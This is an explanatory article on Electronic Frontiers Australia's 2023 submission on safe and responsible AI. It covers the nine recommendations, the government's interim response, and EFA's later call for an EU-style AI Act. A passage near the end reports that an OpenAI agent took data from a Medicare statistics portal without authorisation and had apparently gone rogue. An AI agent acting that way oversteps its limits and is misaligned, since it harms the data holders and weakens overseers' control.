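# Electronic Frontiers Australia's 2023 submission on Safe and Responsible AI in Australia

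## What was the 2023 consultation, and what did EFA send to it?

In June 2023 the Australian government asked the public how it should govern artificial intelligence (AI). Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA), a civil-liberties group, replied with *Safe and Responsible AI* (2023), a twelve-page submission that makes nine recommendations. Broadly, EFA wanted the government to enforce existing laws, give people rights they could enforce in court, and prohibit some uses of AI. The government published its first response to the consultation as a whole, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), on 17 January 2024. In it, the government committed to some voluntary measures and to considering binding ones.

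EFA was established in January 1994. It is a national, not-for-profit membership organisation, independent of government and business and funded by subscriptions and donations. Its stated aims are to protect the civil liberties of people who use or are affected by digital communications systems, and to educate the public about the issues. According to an Electronic Frontiers Australia appeal for donations, volunteers write its submissions. Justin Warren, the chair in 2023, signed the AI submission with the vice-chair, Kathryn Gledhill-Tucker. EFA had already responded to a consultation on an AI ethics framework in 2019. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Submission to the Senate Standing Committee on Environment and Communications* (2026) addresses AI and data centres and bears the name of a later chair, John Pane.

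### The discussion paper

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources issued its discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, on 1 June 2023. The minister, Ed Husic, released it alongside a scientific report on generative AI from the National Science and Technology Council. In the media release, *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic wrote that Australia already had some safeguards and that the task was to consider whether they were "fit for purpose".

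The consultation also had an economic motive. *An AI balancing act*, a guide from the law firm MinterEllison (Mellis and Thomas, 2023), reports the department's view that Australians had little trust in AI and that this had held back its adoption. On this view, better regulation would both manage risk and get more people using the technology. One consultation question assumed that goal, asking what could raise public trust "to encourage more people to use AI", and EFA objected to the premise.

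The consultation's scope was wide. The department used "governance" to mean voluntary mechanisms as well as law, according to *Mind the Gap*, a briefing by the law firm Cornwalls that reprints all 20 questions. The department counted simple rule-based algorithms as AI, along with neural networks, and included automated decision-making that might not involve AI. The questions began with definitions and gaps in existing law, then covered other countries' approaches, government use, transparency and bans. The last seven were about a "risk-based approach", in which legal duties grow with the assessed risk of a use.

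At the time, Australia had no statute written for AI. According to Mellis and Thomas, general laws applied depending on what a system did, such as the Privacy Act 1988 if its developers used personal information, or the Australian Consumer Law if a company sold it as a consumer product. Sector laws also applied, including the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989 for AI systems used as medical devices. The AI Ethics Framework of November 2019 added eight voluntary principles. The Privacy Act was under review, and one proposal would have required organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they used personal information in automated decisions with serious effects on people.

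The European Union's AI Act, the most developed foreign model, was still a draft. The European Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023, two weeks after the discussion paper appeared, and EU negotiators reached agreement only in December.

The department offered a three-tier risk framework modelled on the EU's. *Calculated risk* (North, 2023), a commentary from the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, calls it a "possible draft". The table combines the accounts in two other law-firm briefings, Mallesons' *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia* and Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023).

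| Tier | Definition | Draft duties | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor impacts that are limited, reversible or brief | Basic self-assessment, a general explanation, user training, internal monitoring | Spam filters, computer chess, chatbots that direct consumers to service options |
| Medium | High impacts that are ongoing and difficult to reverse | Comprehensive self-assessment, plain-language notices, meaningful points of human involvement, recurring training, frequent monitoring | Preliminary assessment of a business loan applicant's creditworthiness, generative AI that assesses teachers and students, chatbots that direct citizens to emergency services |
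| High | Very high impacts that are systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Impact assessment with peer review by external experts, published explanations, external audits | Surgical robots, real-time decisions in self-driving cars |

An organisation would work out which tier its application belonged to and then meet that tier's duties. A chatbot's tier depended on how it was used. One that guided shoppers through a company's existing menu was low risk, and one that directed people to emergency services was medium risk. According to Sidley, a chatbot dealing with vulnerable people in a medical context could be high risk.

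The definitions consider how large and how lasting an impact would be, but not how likely it is. They also provide no obvious tier for a severe harm that ends quickly or a small one that never ends. The duties were not fully settled either. As North notes, the department conceded that human sign-off might be too burdensome for systems that make decisions at scale, and a large share of the AI in use could fit that description.

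None of the tiers banned any use of AI. The high tier set conditions for going ahead. According to Mallesons, one advantage the department saw in the scheme was that it would allow AI in high-risk settings where the risks and costs "are justified and can be explained". The EU draft had a further level, "unacceptable risk", for uses that the law would ban, such as social scoring by governments. North identifies this as a key difference between the two schemes.

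The department had not ruled out bans, however, although the draft scheme did not include them. In the second part of the MinterEllison guide, Mellis and Thomas go through the discussion paper's possible measures, which range from new legislation and industry codes to technical standards and public education, and include "bans, prohibitions and moratoriums". Questions 10 and 12 were directly about bans.

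### The submission

EFA addressed its reply to the department's Technology Strategy Branch and marked it "By web form". The reply opens with a covering letter, a half-page introduction and the list of recommendations. It then goes through the department's questions in their original order, with EFA's answers underneath. Thirteen footnotes cite newspaper reports, EU documents and a little legal scholarship. The tone is blunt and sometimes sarcastic.

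The nine recommendations are these, with the question that prompted each:

1. Enforce existing technology-neutral, principles-based legislation rather than rush to create technology-specific legislation (introduction only).
2. Amend the Privacy Act to give individuals and groups strong privacy protections (question 2).
3. Adopt individual and collective rights of action, meaning the power to sue directly without waiting for a regulator, as part of a "graduated model" of regulation (question 2).
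4. Coordinate with the states and territories on a uniform, harmonised framework (question 4).
5. Hold private organisations that act for the government to all the regulations that bind the government (question 6).
6. Require the government to compensate people and groups for harm caused by its failure to implement automated systems safely (question 7).
7. Entitle individuals harmed by government systems to exemplary damages, which go beyond compensation in order to punish and deter (question 7).
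8. Include in any risk-based framework a category of "unacceptable risk" that prohibits certain applications or practices (question 10).
9. Mandate responsible AI through regulation rather than voluntary principles (question 20).

Numbers 5 to 7 of the nine concern the conduct of the government and its contractors. Robodebt, the unlawful automated scheme for raising welfare debts, strongly influenced that emphasis. A royal commission had reported on the scheme in July 2023.

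The nine recommendations on the submission's summary page leave out two things EFA wanted. One is a "Federally enforceable human rights framework", which EFA calls the most important aspect of AI regulation in its introduction. The other is a set of guidelines on data provenance, the record of where training data came from and how it was collected, which EFA proposes in its answer on transparency.

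EFA answered 13 of the 20 questions. It skipped question 3, on non-regulatory initiatives, and questions 15 to 19, and on question 13, about testing and certification infrastructure, it wrote that it had "no specific notes". Most of the gaps are in the seven questions on the risk-based approach, of which EFA answered only the first, on whether to have one, and the last, on whether to make it compulsory. So it offered no view on the detailed elements of the draft scheme, on how the scheme might fit with existing privacy assessments, or on how it should treat general-purpose systems such as large language models. EFA gave no reason for the gaps. Limited volunteer time may partly explain them, as may EFA's doubts about the whole approach, which it set out under question 14.

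The date of the submission is unclear. Briefings from June and July 2023 give 26 July as the closing date, but the Australian Government later recorded that the consultation ran until 4 August. Copyright Agency's *Submissions on Safe and Responsible AI available online* (2023) also gives 4 August, so the department evidently extended the deadline. The file name of EFA's PDF contains that date too, but the covering letter is dated 13 August, nine days after the consultation closed, and EFA's website dates its post of the submission to 24 August.

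The footnotes help a little in dating the submission. With one exception, the latest item they cite is a news story of 14 July, which fits a text written close to the deadline. The exception is a reference to prison statistics that carries the date 5 October 2023, later than every other date connected with the document. Either that date is a mistake or EFA replaced the file after first posting it. EFA most likely finished the text around 4 August and dated the letter afterwards, but the evidence does not show which day it sent the submission, so the safest date is simply August 2023.

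EFA published the submission itself, but it is unclear whether the department also did. The government stated that it had put all non-confidential responses on its consultation website. HSF Kramer (2023), a law firm, reported that the department had published 448 of more than 500 responses. Neither source lists the published responses.

### The interim response

The government drew on more than the written submissions. The department's summary of the response, published by the Australian Government, also counts 345 people at virtual town halls and over 200 at roundtables, and it puts the share of submissions from individuals at over 20%. Five principles were to guide what followed. The government would take a risk-based approach, keep burdens "balanced and proportionate", work collaboratively and transparently, act as a trusted international partner, and put people and communities first.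 It sorted its next steps into four groups:

- preventing harm through testing, transparency and accountability
- clarifying and strengthening existing laws
- working with other countries on AI safety
- maximising the benefits of AI.

In those next steps, the Australian Government wrote "will" without qualification only for voluntary or preparatory actions. It would ask the National AI Centre to develop a voluntary AI Safety Standard with industry, begin work on the merits of voluntary labels and watermarks for AI-generated material, and carry forward the commitments it had made at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. It was also setting up a temporary expert advisory group. On binding rules, the government said only that it "will consider and consult on the case for and the form of" mandatory guardrails, meaning binding duties on those who develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings.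 It would also "consider" suggestions for strengthening existing laws and the need for an AI investment plan.

Even on the guardrails, the response is not quite consistent. In an early passage, the government is considering "what" mandatory safeguards are appropriate, which assumes that some are. In a later one, it is considering "whether" they are appropriate. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, the minister, Husic, listed the voluntary standard, the labelling work and the advisory group as immediate actions, but said the government was "now considering" mandatory guardrails. Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* told clients that the government would seek to regulate AI and that only the method was undecided. Only the earlier passage supports that reading. Either way, the response was a policy statement and created no new legal duties.

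EFA's name does not appear in the text of the government's interim response as archived in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The AGORA copy may omit footnotes, so the official PDF may mention EFA in passing. The government quoted UNICEF, the industry body Insurtech Australia and a professor, Rocky Scopelliti. It also based a diagram of AI harms on the submission of ADM+S, a research centre for automated decision-making, a citation that Campbell (2024) reported in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response*. The government listed "digital rights and advocacy groups" among those it had heard from, which fits EFA but does not identify it. There were more than 500 submissions, and many made overlapping points, so a match between what EFA asked for and what the government did is not evidence that EFA brought it about.

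## Did EFA want a new AI law?

In August 2023, EFA mostly did not want a new AI law. It wanted binding rules but thought Australia could get most of them by enforcing and fixing laws that already applied to everyone. By 2025, it was demanding a dedicated AI Act.

Electronic Frontiers Australia's 2023 position on new AI law is mixed. In recommendation 1, it prefers enforcing technology-neutral law, which regulates conduct or harm whatever tool is used, to rushing out technology-specific law. But in recommendation 9 it calls for regulation to make responsible AI compulsory, and in its answer to question 5, on other countries' measures, it recommends bringing Australian legislation into line with the EU's AI Act, a clear example of technology-specific law.

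### Do the recommendations fit together?

Recommendations 1 and 9 are fairly easy to reconcile. Question 20 asked whether a risk-based approach should be a voluntary tool or "be mandated through regulation". EFA chose the second option and reused the question's wording. Just before recommendation 9, it added that this does not require "a new suite of legislation", and that the government should first examine how well existing law works. So "regulation" here means binding law, including existing law, in contrast to unenforceable documents like the AI Ethics Principles.

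EFA did not oppose new statutes in general. It wanted an amended Privacy Act, new rights to sue and a federal human rights framework, none of which is specific to AI.

The EU AI Act is harder to reconcile with recommendation 1. EFA may have seen no conflict because it considered the Act "technology-neutral", as it says in its answer to question 14. The Act is neutral between AI techniques, since the EU definition that EFA quotes covers any "machine-based system" with some autonomy and does not single out a technique such as neural networks. But the Act applies only to AI, so it is not neutral in the sense that recommendation 1 requires.

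Alternatively, EFA may have meant that Australia should match the EU's level of protection through general law. It calls international measures a "high watermark" and says that all governance measures should rest on principles. This reading fits the EU's general privacy law, which EFA mentions in the same sentence, but it fits less well with the AI Act's prohibitions, which EFA also wanted to copy. EFA itself complained of a "severe lack of legislation" on biometric surveillance, so Australia would have to legislate a ban before it could enforce one.

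The positions are therefore mostly consistent. EFA's wording suggests a preference more than a principle. It said there was "likely" no need for technology-specific law and that the government should not be "rushing" into it.

### Why EFA preferred general law

One of EFA's arguments was that the law should not depend on a definition of AI. Experts disagree about the definition, and EFA thought rules about behaviour and outcomes would be harder for companies to bypass and slower to become outdated. Its example was Robodebt, which did not use AI, so an AI law might not have covered it. The department's scope partly met this objection, since it included automated decision-making without AI. But a broader definition makes the law less specific to AI, which is roughly EFA's point.

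EFA also used an idea from the legal scholar Elise Bant to address a problem that automation creates for general law. Many legal wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer intended, but when a program makes the decision, there may be no employee who intended anything in that case. Bant argues that a corporation shows its intentions through the systems of conduct it adopts and operates, so a court could infer the intention from the system. EFA treated AI as another such system, an easier way for people to get an outcome they would pursue anyway, and said a person should always be responsible. If courts took this view, existing law could cover much automated wrongdoing. It is less clear what they would do about a system that behaves in a way its developer neither wanted nor foresaw.

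Question 8 asked when technology-specific solutions are better than generic ones. EFA answered that most of AI's risks are those of any human decision-making system, and that the main difference is "speed, scope, and scale". The same rules could apply, with a principle of proportionality under which conduct that is bad at small scale is worse at large scale. EFA accepted that at some point the difference becomes one of kind, and gave the example of speeding. Going slightly over the limit to overtake might be acceptable, going far over it is an offence, and consistently driving at dangerous speeds is more serious again. The law is based more on the risk than on the type of vehicle.

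The analogy only partly supports EFA's case. A driver who speeds commits an offence even without hitting anyone, so a speed limit is ex ante regulation, meaning it applies before harm occurs. Road law also has many rules for particular machines, such as design standards for cars and separate licences for trucks.

EFA objected most strongly to voluntary schemes. It argued that self-regulation leaves too much discretion to those who develop and deploy AI, and that neither companies nor public bodies can be trusted to act in individuals' best interests. It considered the AI Ethics Principles admirable but "fundamentally ineffective and unenforceable". It said regulators such as the OAIC, the national privacy regulator, needed enough money and power to enforce the law, but even then could not pursue every violation. Recommendation 1 was consistent with changing existing law. Where that law was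 failing to prevent harm, EFA wanted the government to find out why and fix it as a priority.

Recommendation 4 called for harmonising state and federal law. EFA argued that differing rules burden people and organisations that operate in more than one jurisdiction, and that an unscrupulous operator could "jurisdiction shop" for the most favourable ones. EFA did not discuss what should happen where one state already had stronger protections than the rest. The government reported that other submissions also wanted harmonised settings, and said it would keep working with the states and territories.

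### The objection to risk-based regulation

EFA was much more of an outlier on risk. In its answer to question 14, it rejected the basis for the department's three risk tiers. It argued that risk assessment needs data from past incidents, and that AI was too new to have much, so any assessment would be speculation. It called the approach "fundamentally flawed". EFA did accept that automating a well-known process with a long record of good practice is less likely to go wrong in unexpected ways. But it considered it reckless to automate a new process with no such record, and suggested that doing so should fail a probity test of "due diligence, expertise, and skill".

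The best reply is that a regulator can decide how much care a system requires without knowing how often it will fail. The draft tiers already worked without likelihoods. A regulator doesn't need a long history of accidents to see that a surgical robot's mistake could be irreversible. An unknown likelihood of harm is a reason to do more testing before release, not to give up on assessment.

EFA's own proposals also depended on judging risk. Its distinction between familiar and new processes is a rough risk assessment. It wanted a lower threshold of acceptable risk for opaque systems and wanted assessors to consider extreme bias. Under question 11, it proposed running small, tightly controlled trials and publishing both positive and negative findings. This would help produce the evidence it said was missing.

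The objection is still partly right. Judging severity also takes some knowledge of how people will use a system and how it can fail, which is hard to get for a general-purpose model. And a company that assesses itself has a reason to underestimate the risk. In its interim response, the Australian Government reported both concerns from submissions, and doubts that any framework could reliably predict and quantify risks. It still found "consensus" that a risk-based approach was appropriate.

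### The government's different conclusion

The government largely agreed with EFA about what made AI different. It said in the interim response that the speed and scale of AI systems "uniquely exacerbates harms" and makes some of them irreversible. But it concluded from this that "an AI-specific response may be needed".

The government and EFA disagreed about prevention. The government thought existing laws did not adequately prevent AI-related harms. Under EFA's principle of proportionality, the law would treat large-scale harm more severely, but a heavier penalty afterwards does not undo irreversible harm. The government had not decided on an AI Act, however, and left open whether to amend existing laws or create "a new dedicated legislative framework".

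The government also reported that industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws through amendments or guidance, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a specific AI Act, like those the EU, Canada and Korea were pursuing. EFA was close to industry in its choice of legal instrument, but closer to the consumer groups in its distrust of companies and its demand for enforceable rights.

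EFA's position was far from that of some supporters of lighter measures, as two other submissions that the government quoted show. Insurtech Australia backed practical guidance and education, which it expected to increase AI adoption and encourage legal and responsible use. Rocky Scopelliti wanted the government to foster partnerships between researchers, industry and civil society to promote responsible innovation. EFA, by contrast, argued that the case for more AI "has not yet been made", and that those who want to deploy it must show that it is valuable and safe. The quoted passages are short and do not show whether Insurtech Australia or Scopelliti wanted an AI Act.

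### Guardrails, a pause and a plan

In September 2024 the industry department published a proposals paper on the mandatory guardrails that the interim response had promised to consider. It proposed ten for high-risk AI. They covered accountability, risk management, data governance, testing, human oversight, notice to users, ways to challenge outcomes, information-sharing along the supply chain, record-keeping and conformity assessment. The department offered three ways to legislate them:

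- adapt existing laws, one field at a time
- pass a framework law that defines the guardrails, and amend existing laws to apply them
- pass a new AI Act for the whole economy.

EFA's 2023 position fits the first option best. The third is the kind of law it had called likely unnecessary.

In March 2025, Electronic Frontiers Australia responded to a report by the news outlet InnovationAus that the government had paused its plans for mandatory guardrails. John Pane, by then EFA's chair, said voluntary guardrails were "just barely a step above no regulation".

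In *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of its December 2025 National AI Plan, the Australian Government chose to rely on "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks" and left each regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field. A new AI Safety Institute would test and monitor AI and advise regulators. The government said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. In April 2026, it repeated in its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* that established laws remained the foundation.

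On its face, the government's choice of technology-neutral law over a new AI Act matched recommendation 1. But EFA had attached conditions to that choice, and the safety chapter does not meet them. EFA had asked the government to enforce and repair existing law, but the plan mostly kept it under review. The chapter does not commit to a federal human rights framework or wider rights to sue. It promises regulators technical advice from the Institute, but no extra money or powers for the OAIC. Privacy reform was still unfinished. The plan relies on voluntary guidance for responsible business practice, which EFA had rejected in recommendation 9.

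### How EFA moved

By the time the plan appeared, EFA was no longer asking for recommendation 1. In a March 2025 statement, it had already called for a legal framework with mandatory risk assessments in fields such as healthcare and finance. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, warned against new laws that would stifle AI. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2025) replied by calling for a human rights based framework "modelled on the European Union AI Act".

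In December Electronic Frontiers Australia condemned the government's reliance on a "patchwork of existing, predominantly post-fact laws" and demanded "strong EU style ex ante AI laws". It argued that enforcement after the event comes too late when harms can go undetected and spread instantly. It also objected that duties would be scattered across privacy, consumer, workplace, discrimination and other laws not designed to fit together, and that already stretched regulators such as the OAIC would have to enforce them. Pane compared the plan with the "light touch" privacy rules introduced for the private sector in 2000, which he called an abject failure. EFA now doubted that general law could cope with the speed and scale of AI, which it had cited in 2023 as reasons to apply general principles more strictly.

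Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres* (2026), a 24 June submission to a Senate committee, gives the fullest version of the new position. It proposes an Artificial Intelligence (Safety, Accountability and Transparency) Act, aligned with the EU's AI Act. High-impact systems would need safety testing before release. If a system was too opaque for a victim to trace the fault, the law would presume that the system had caused the harm unless the defendant showed otherwise. An independent Australian AI Safety Commission could require testing and incident reports, and impose civil penalties.

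EFA supported this by comparing AI to aviation, medicines and motor vehicles, which all face safety rules before they reach the public. This reverses its 2023 reasoning, which treated AI like other conduct and concluded that it needed no law of its own. In 2026 EFA instead grouped AI with hazardous products that have their own laws, and treated AI's lack of one as the anomaly. The proposed Act would also scale its duties to risk, the approach that EFA had called fundamentally flawed.

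When EFA declared in its August 2025 statement that "technological neutrality is imaginary", it was referring to the values built into technology, not to technology-neutral law. It went on to explain that technology is not free of human ideology or bias. EFA had made much the same claim in 2023, when it wrote that any engineered system reflects the intentions and biases of its designers, so this line does not itself mark a change in its position.

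EFA still wanted human rights law, privacy reform, prohibited uses and better-resourced regulators, and it still distrusted voluntary schemes. In its June 2026 submission, EFA stresses this continuity, tracing its "longstanding position" on human rights, privacy and rights of action back to August 2023. The submission leaves out recommendation 1, and EFA doesn't explain in any of these statements why it dropped it. The most likely reason is that EFA had backed existing law on the understanding that the government would strengthen and enforce it, and the government had not done so. In 2026, EFA was complaining that the next round of privacy reform had "inexplicably stalled". The change of chair may also have contributed.

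### The 2026 standards and the Medicare breach

Three weeks after that submission, the government changed course too, announcing that it would write a set of Australian Standards for AI and expected to legislate them early in 2027. A note by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), dates the announcement to a speech by the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 15 July. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, describes the standards as mainly about large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply and pay their full share of grid connection costs. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the work. EFA had asked in June for binding law to replace the government's voluntary expectations for data centres, so the plan met part of its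 request, though local councils and community groups had also been pressing for limits.

In September, the department followed with a consultation paper on AI training and large data centres, PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026). According to Neely's *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026), the paper's proposals covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions, such as incident reporting, for training frontier AI (the most advanced models).

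A security breach then widened the plan. On 18 June an agent developed by OpenAI, an AI system that can carry out tasks on its own, took information without authorisation from a public Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November Albanese announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, which would enforce the standards against every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks and quickly report incidents, including behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

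Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that companies could face penalties for refusing independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident but has not released the full report.

The breach is a difficult case for EFA's 2023 position. ABC News reported that it was not clear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, and enforcement cannot help where no law covers the conduct. The rapid review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its AI model engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This offence would not require proof of intention. Bant's approach would be hard to apply here, because it infers a company's intention from the system it operates, and OpenAI's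 agent had apparently gone rogue. But Parliament could write a general offence of failing to prevent harm by automated systems, without mentioning AI. The case suggests a gap in existing law, but does not settle whether filling it requires an AI-specific law.

As of late November the standards were still a plan. Neely described the outcome as a series of AI obligations, each with its own timetable, rather than one AI law. The government had also released draft bills on privacy and a digital duty of care. The planned standards would be binding, specific to AI and partly ex ante, which is closer to what EFA has asked for since 2025 than anything in the National AI Plan. But they are aimed at data centres and frontier developers, whereas the Act EFA proposed would also cover high-impact uses such as hiring, credit and medical diagnosis. EFA does not appear to have responded publicly to either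 the July or the November announcement.

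## Which rights and outright bans did EFA ask for?

EFA asked for human rights that people could enforce under federal law, stronger privacy protection with a right to sue, and a ban on certain uses of AI. Australians have since gained the right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, which meets part of the privacy request. Australia still has no federal human rights act or general list of prohibited AI uses.

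### Human rights

EFA wanted Australia to base all new technology law on a federally enforceable human rights framework. It wrote in 2023 that it had "consistently asserted" this point in earlier consultations, and cited its 2019 submission on the AI ethics framework.

In its answer on bans, EFA argued that a country has to know its principles before it can prohibit a practice on principle. EFA thought Australia did not, because it had no bill of rights and had never settled the basis of its liberal democracy. One result, in EFA's view, was that Australians condemned authoritarian practices abroad but accepted the same conduct from their own governments. EFA also rejected the department's claim that Australia had "strong foundations" for leading in responsible AI, because the Privacy Act was still under review and there was no federally enforceable right to privacy.

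The argument is weaker for bans than for rights. Parliament can ban a practice by ordinary statute without first agreeing on a bill of rights, and EFA could already name practices to ban. A rights law would also let people challenge uses of AI that Parliament had not foreseen. How much this would help depends on details that EFA left out, including which rights the law would protect and whether it would bind companies. The human rights acts in Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory mainly bind public authorities, so a federal act on the same model would not directly apply to most commercial AI.

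The Australian Government's interim response listed human rights among the things that AI outputs might compromise, but proposed no human rights act. A parliamentary committee recommended one in May 2024. That October, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Guardrails for High-risk AI* (2024) pointed out that, without such an act, any test for high-risk AI would have to refer expressly to domestic and international human rights law. This supports EFA's claim that Australia lacked a ready standard. The government has not taken up the proposal in its AI policy. Its *AI Consumer safety priorities*, from about July 2026, covers privacy, consumer law and workplace safety but not a human rights act.

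### Privacy and the right to sue

EFA thought existing privacy and consumer law provided "some scaffolding" but left too much to regulators, who could fail to act. It therefore asked for a stronger Privacy Act and for rights to sue, both individually and collectively. As an example of a missing right, EFA gave a tort of serious breach of privacy, which is a civil wrong that would entitle the victim to sue.

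EFA described its "graduated model" only briefly. A person harmed by a breach could sue, and people harmed by the same practice could sue together, which would let regulators concentrate on "systemic or egregious" cases. If a shop misused one customer's data, for instance, the customer could go to court while the OAIC investigated a practice common to the whole industry. EFA also wanted to spread power more widely so that enforcement did not depend on one agency's priorities.

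The main difficulty with private claims is that going to court is expensive. EFA argued that victims with claims against the government should not have to mount "costly and time consuming legal challenges". Someone suing a large company has the same problem, and the legal bill may exceed the damages. Collective actions spread the cost, but they don't help people who never learn that a system used their data. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the proposals paper on mandatory guardrails, acknowledged "practical challenges in questions of proof" for people trying to use existing rights. Private claims could take some work off the regulator, as EFA hoped, but the regulator would still have to find the harms that victims don't know about.

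EFA did not explain what it meant by privacy protection for groups. The Privacy Act protects information about identifiable people, but a system can disadvantage a community without identifying anyone in it, for example by giving a whole suburb a poor credit score. If EFA had this sort of harm in mind, the law would have to recognise the harm as well as give groups a right to sue.

Parliament created a privacy tort in the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, and people have been able to use it since June 2025. Wotton Kearney's *Australian Privacy Act Reforms* (2026) describes the Act as the first round of reform. When the bill was before Parliament, the legal directory Best Lawyers explained that the tort would let individuals take action independently of the privacy regulator. According to the Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Privacy Reform* (2026), the tort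 is technology-neutral, can apply to individuals and corporations, and permits conduct that the public interest justifies.

This closely matches EFA's example but does not cover all of recommendation 3. The invasion must be serious, and the defendant must have acted intentionally or recklessly. A company that carelessly exposed people's data would probably not be liable under the tort, even if many people were harmed. In one of the first cases, *Kurraba Group v Williams* (2025), a New South Wales judge granted a temporary injunction in a dispute over a man's campaign against a property developer. The case did not involve AI.

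A direct right of action would go further by letting people sue over breaches of the Privacy Act itself. The government left it out of the second round of reform, released in draft on 31 August 2026. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes the omission in *Privacy reset on a deadline* (2026) and expects that the government won't be willing to go beyond the draft.

The draft would strengthen the Privacy Act in other ways. Under the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026), an organisation could generally collect, use or disclose personal information only if doing so was "fair and reasonable in the circumstances". It would have to consider what a reasonable person would expect, whether less information would be enough, and whether any harm was proportionate to the benefits. Inferences that an AI system drew about someone would count as collected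 information. People could also ask large digital platforms to erase their data.

EFA's model would have reduced the OAIC's workload by letting people go to court. The department also wants to reduce that workload, but under its approach people would generally have to complain to the organisation concerned, which would have 60 days to respond, before going to the OAIC. The OAIC would also get clearer powers to group similar complaints.

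### The four practices

EFA wanted an "unacceptable risk" category, which the department's draft lacked, because it thought some practices were too dangerous to allow even with safeguards. It quoted four examples from a European Parliament briefing on the EU's draft AI Act. The final Act's prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025, are broader on three of the four.

| EFA's list in 2023 | Final EU Act |
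|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation through "subliminal techniques" | Also covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting groups who are vulnerable because of physical or mental disability | Also covers vulnerability due to age or a person's social or economic situation |
| Social scoring by public authorities or on their behalf | Covers private organisations too, if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
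| Real-time biometric identification by police in public places, "except in a limited number of cases" | Keeps exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes |

The final Act also bans four practices that EFA did not list:

- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
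- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer sensitive traits such as race or political opinions.

EFA could have asked for more at the time. It took its bans from the briefing's list, which came from the European Commission's original 2021 proposal. The European Parliament's June 2023 version was stricter and removed the police exceptions for real-time identification. EFA cited the Parliament's version for its definition of AI but didn't use it for its bans.

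EFA's position on facial recognition is also unclear. The list it endorsed covers only real-time use by police. But in answer to question 12, about banning facial recognition "in certain circumstances", EFA said without that qualification that social scoring and facial recognition should be "outright banned". It worried that surveillance would become normal and that the country might pass "a point of no return". It also noted that people cannot change their faces after a data breach. These reasons apply to shops as much as to the police, so EFA may have wanted a broader ban than the EU's.

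### Should trade matter?

Question 12 was about how bans would affect the technology sector and trade. EFA called this approach "cold and amoral". It compared the question to asking whether a ban on the mass imprisonment of politicians would hurt exports, when nobody would seriously weigh the politicians' freedom against the profits of prison builders. EFA then sarcastically suggested that the government look into saving on the aged pension with a scheme for people over 70 modelled on *Logan's Run*, a film in which the state kills people at a set age.

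EFA's sarcastic point is that profits cannot justify a practice that violates basic rights. This is convincing for social scoring by the state, which EFA considered incompatible with liberal democracy under any safeguards. It is less convincing for facial recognition, which can be used to unlock a phone, find a missing child or track everyone at a protest. Legislators who want to ban only the tracking of protesters need to know what else their wording would stop and who would be worse off. EU lawmakers made such judgements when they wrote the police exceptions, which EFA quoted without objection.

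EFA also used an economic argument when it helped its case, saying under question 5 that consistency with international rules would give Australian organisations "interoperability". Trade effects are a bad reason to permit a serious violation of rights, but they are fair to consider when deciding how broad a ban should be. The government would have to consider them under its own principle that regulation should be "balanced and proportionate".

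### Bias in policing and prisons

EFA's example of bias was the imprisonment of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, who made up 3% of Australia's population but close to a third of its prisoners. It argued that AI systems replicate the bias of the system that produced their training data, so using them in law enforcement or prisons could entrench the disparity. More data from the same biased system would not help.

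For example, a model trained on arrest records learns partly who commits crimes and partly whom the police choose to stop. If police then use its predictions to decide where to patrol, they will make more arrests in the same communities, and those arrests will seem to confirm the predictions.

The prison figures show how much harm such a system could do, but they do not measure the bias of any particular system, and EFA did not name an Australian example. EFA asked assessors to consider "extreme bias" when rating an AI system's risk, but did not ask for a ban on AI in policing or sentencing. In its 2024 proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked how its principles for identifying high-risk AI could better capture harms to First Nations people, communities and Country.

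### The government's response on bans

Other submitters also wanted bans. The Australian Government's interim response reported that submissions had suggested prohibiting behavioural manipulation, social scoring and "real-time widescale facial recognition", but its next steps included no ban. The government promised to consider safeguards for AI in "legitimate, high-risk settings". This phrase implies that some settings are not legitimate, but it doesn't specify which ones or what should happen to them. On privacy, the government relied on reforms already under way.

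The department returned to the question of bans in September 2024. In a proposals paper, it named prohibition as a possible preventive measure and asked whether the government should consider banning any high-risk uses. The Australian Human Rights Commission replied that some uses should be prohibited. It also called for a moratorium on facial recognition in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects until Parliament passed a specific law. The government then dropped the mandatory guardrails in favour of existing law, and no general list of banned uses followed.

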